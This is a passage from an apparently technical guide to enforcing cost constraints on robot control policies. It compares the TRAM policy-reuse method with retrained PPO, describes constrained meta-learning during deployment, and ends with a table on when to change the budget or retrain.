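
Changing a number is not enough if the operator wants to limit something that the policy never learned about, such as entry into a newly closed area. TRAM, from Chehade and colleagues, reuses a library of old policies in this situation. The policies learned to reach various goals without regard to the new barrier. TRAM first estimates how often each one would enter the barrier. Then, in every state, it gives each policy's possible actions the score

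value for the new goal − c × the policy's risk,

and takes the action with the highest score. The weight c acts as a price on risk. Nobody retrains the policies.

The researchers compared TRAM with the PPO policy described earlier, which had a target of 10% for entering the barrier:

| Method | Reached the goal | Entered the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained on the task | 99.7% | 24.0% |
| TRAM, c = 64,000 | 63.0% | 36.0% |
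| TRAM, c = 128,000 | 36.6% | 29.0% |
| TRAM, c = 1,000,000 | 10.2% | 8.6% |

At the two smaller weights, TRAM was worse than PPO in both respects. At the largest weight, it entered the barrier much less often but failed to reach the goal nine times out of ten. Even its compliance is uncertain, because a separate 300-episode test with the same weight and barrier gave a rate of 11.7%. An operator who needs the robot to reach the goal would probably do better to retrain PPO with a stricter nominal target, although the single PPO run can't show whether that would work.

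Raising c doesn't always make TRAM safer. In another set of tests with the same barrier, when c doubled from 128,000 to 256,000, the rate of entering the barrier rose from 27.0% to 32.7% and the success rate fell from 33.0% to 27.3%. Each setting was tested only once, so some of this may be chance, but there is also no reason, given how the method works, to expect the rate of entering the barrier to fall steadily as c rises. Each policy has one fixed risk score, wherever the robot is. Two policies may go round the barrier on different sides, and switching between them may take the robot straight through it.

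Switching can also help. With a smaller barrier and a different risk score, TRAM reached the goal in 72% of episodes and entered the barrier in 22%. The closest result from using one old policy for the whole episode was reaching the goal in 46% of episodes and entering the barrier in 29%.

TRAM isn't necessarily quicker to set up, either. Training PPO took about 40 minutes. Running each of the library's 39 policies 200 times to estimate its risk would take about two hours in sequence, or three minutes with all of them in parallel. TRAM is most useful when retraining isn't allowed, or when the operator can test many policies at once and accept a low success rate.

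### Adapting during deployment

Sometimes the operator knows the budget but not how the real environment will behave. Constrained meta-learning trains a system on many simulated versions of a task so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Ni and Kamgarpour's method, published in January 2026, starts from a policy that meets the limit in every version, so it begins with the kind of caution that setting one budget is meant to remove.

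In simulation, the algorithm trains this cautious policy and a set of near-optimal policies for representative versions of the task. At deployment, it proceeds as follows:

1. Run the cautious policy, and pick the specialised policy with the highest predicted reward as a candidate.
2. Use the candidate in a small share of episodes, drawn at random.
3. Compare the average reward and cost with the values that training predicted for this mixture.
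4. If they differ by more than the margin of error, discard the candidate and start again with the next one. Otherwise, increase its share.

These trials use the budget that the cautious policy leaves unused. The first share has to be small enough to keep the average within the limit even if the candidate is very bad. For example, if each step contributes between −1 and 1 to the constraint, the discount factor is 0.9 and the cautious policy has a margin of 1, the algorithm's formula gives a first share of about 5%, ignoring estimation errors. With a margin of 0.1, the share is 0.5%. If no policy meets the limit with a margin in every version, the algorithm has no safe policy to start from.

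The theory guarantees, with high probability, that every mixture meets the limit in expectation, though individual episodes can still overspend.

Ni and Kamgarpour tested the method in a 7-by-7 grid where the agent sometimes moves in the wrong direction. The cautious policy was the best policy for the noisiest version of the grid. Over ten test tasks, the method stayed within the limit and lost about half as much reward while learning as the best competing method. The noise levels were close together, which favours this approach. According to the paper's theory, the training phase helps little when the possible tasks are very diverse.

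Han and Feng adapt the policy by changing how much risk it accepts. The policy is cautious while its estimate of the environment is poor and becomes less cautious as the estimate improves. Neither method is needed if only the budget has changed and the policy takes the budget as an input.

### Which option to choose

| Situation | Option | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The policy receives the budget | Enter it and update the remainder | Cost and reward change with the budget |
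| The policy doesn't receive the budget | Use other policies or train a fixed-budget one | A number in the prompt may have no effect |
| Two policies have average costs on either side of an average limit | Mix them, with one draw per episode | The average cost of the mixture |
| Several policies share cost and reward estimates | Switch at every step with CAPS | Compliance at this budget, not averaged over budgets |
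| The policy uses much less than an average limit | Raise the nominal budget | Reward rises, and fresh episodes comply |
| The constraint is new and retraining is possible | Train on the new constraint | The policy meets the true limit |
| The constraint is new and retraining isn't possible | Combine old policies with TRAM | Task success as well as safety |
| The environment is uncertain but resembles the simulations | Constrained meta-learning | The starting policy complies everywhere |

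The operator should enter a stricter budget if the upper bound from fresh episodes exceeds the limit, or if average cost rises over time. It is also sensible to use a stricter budget until the engineer has retested the policy when conditions change, such as when roadworks push more pedestrians onto the robot's route.

Retraining is necessary when changing the budget given to the policy no longer controls the cost. This happens if the smallest and largest budgets produce nearly the same behaviour on hard tasks, if a lower nominal budget doesn't reduce the measured cost, or if even the most cautious available policy exceeds the limit although a compliant policy exists. An operator may also want to retrain if the only compliant setting earns much less reward than a fixed-budget policy would.
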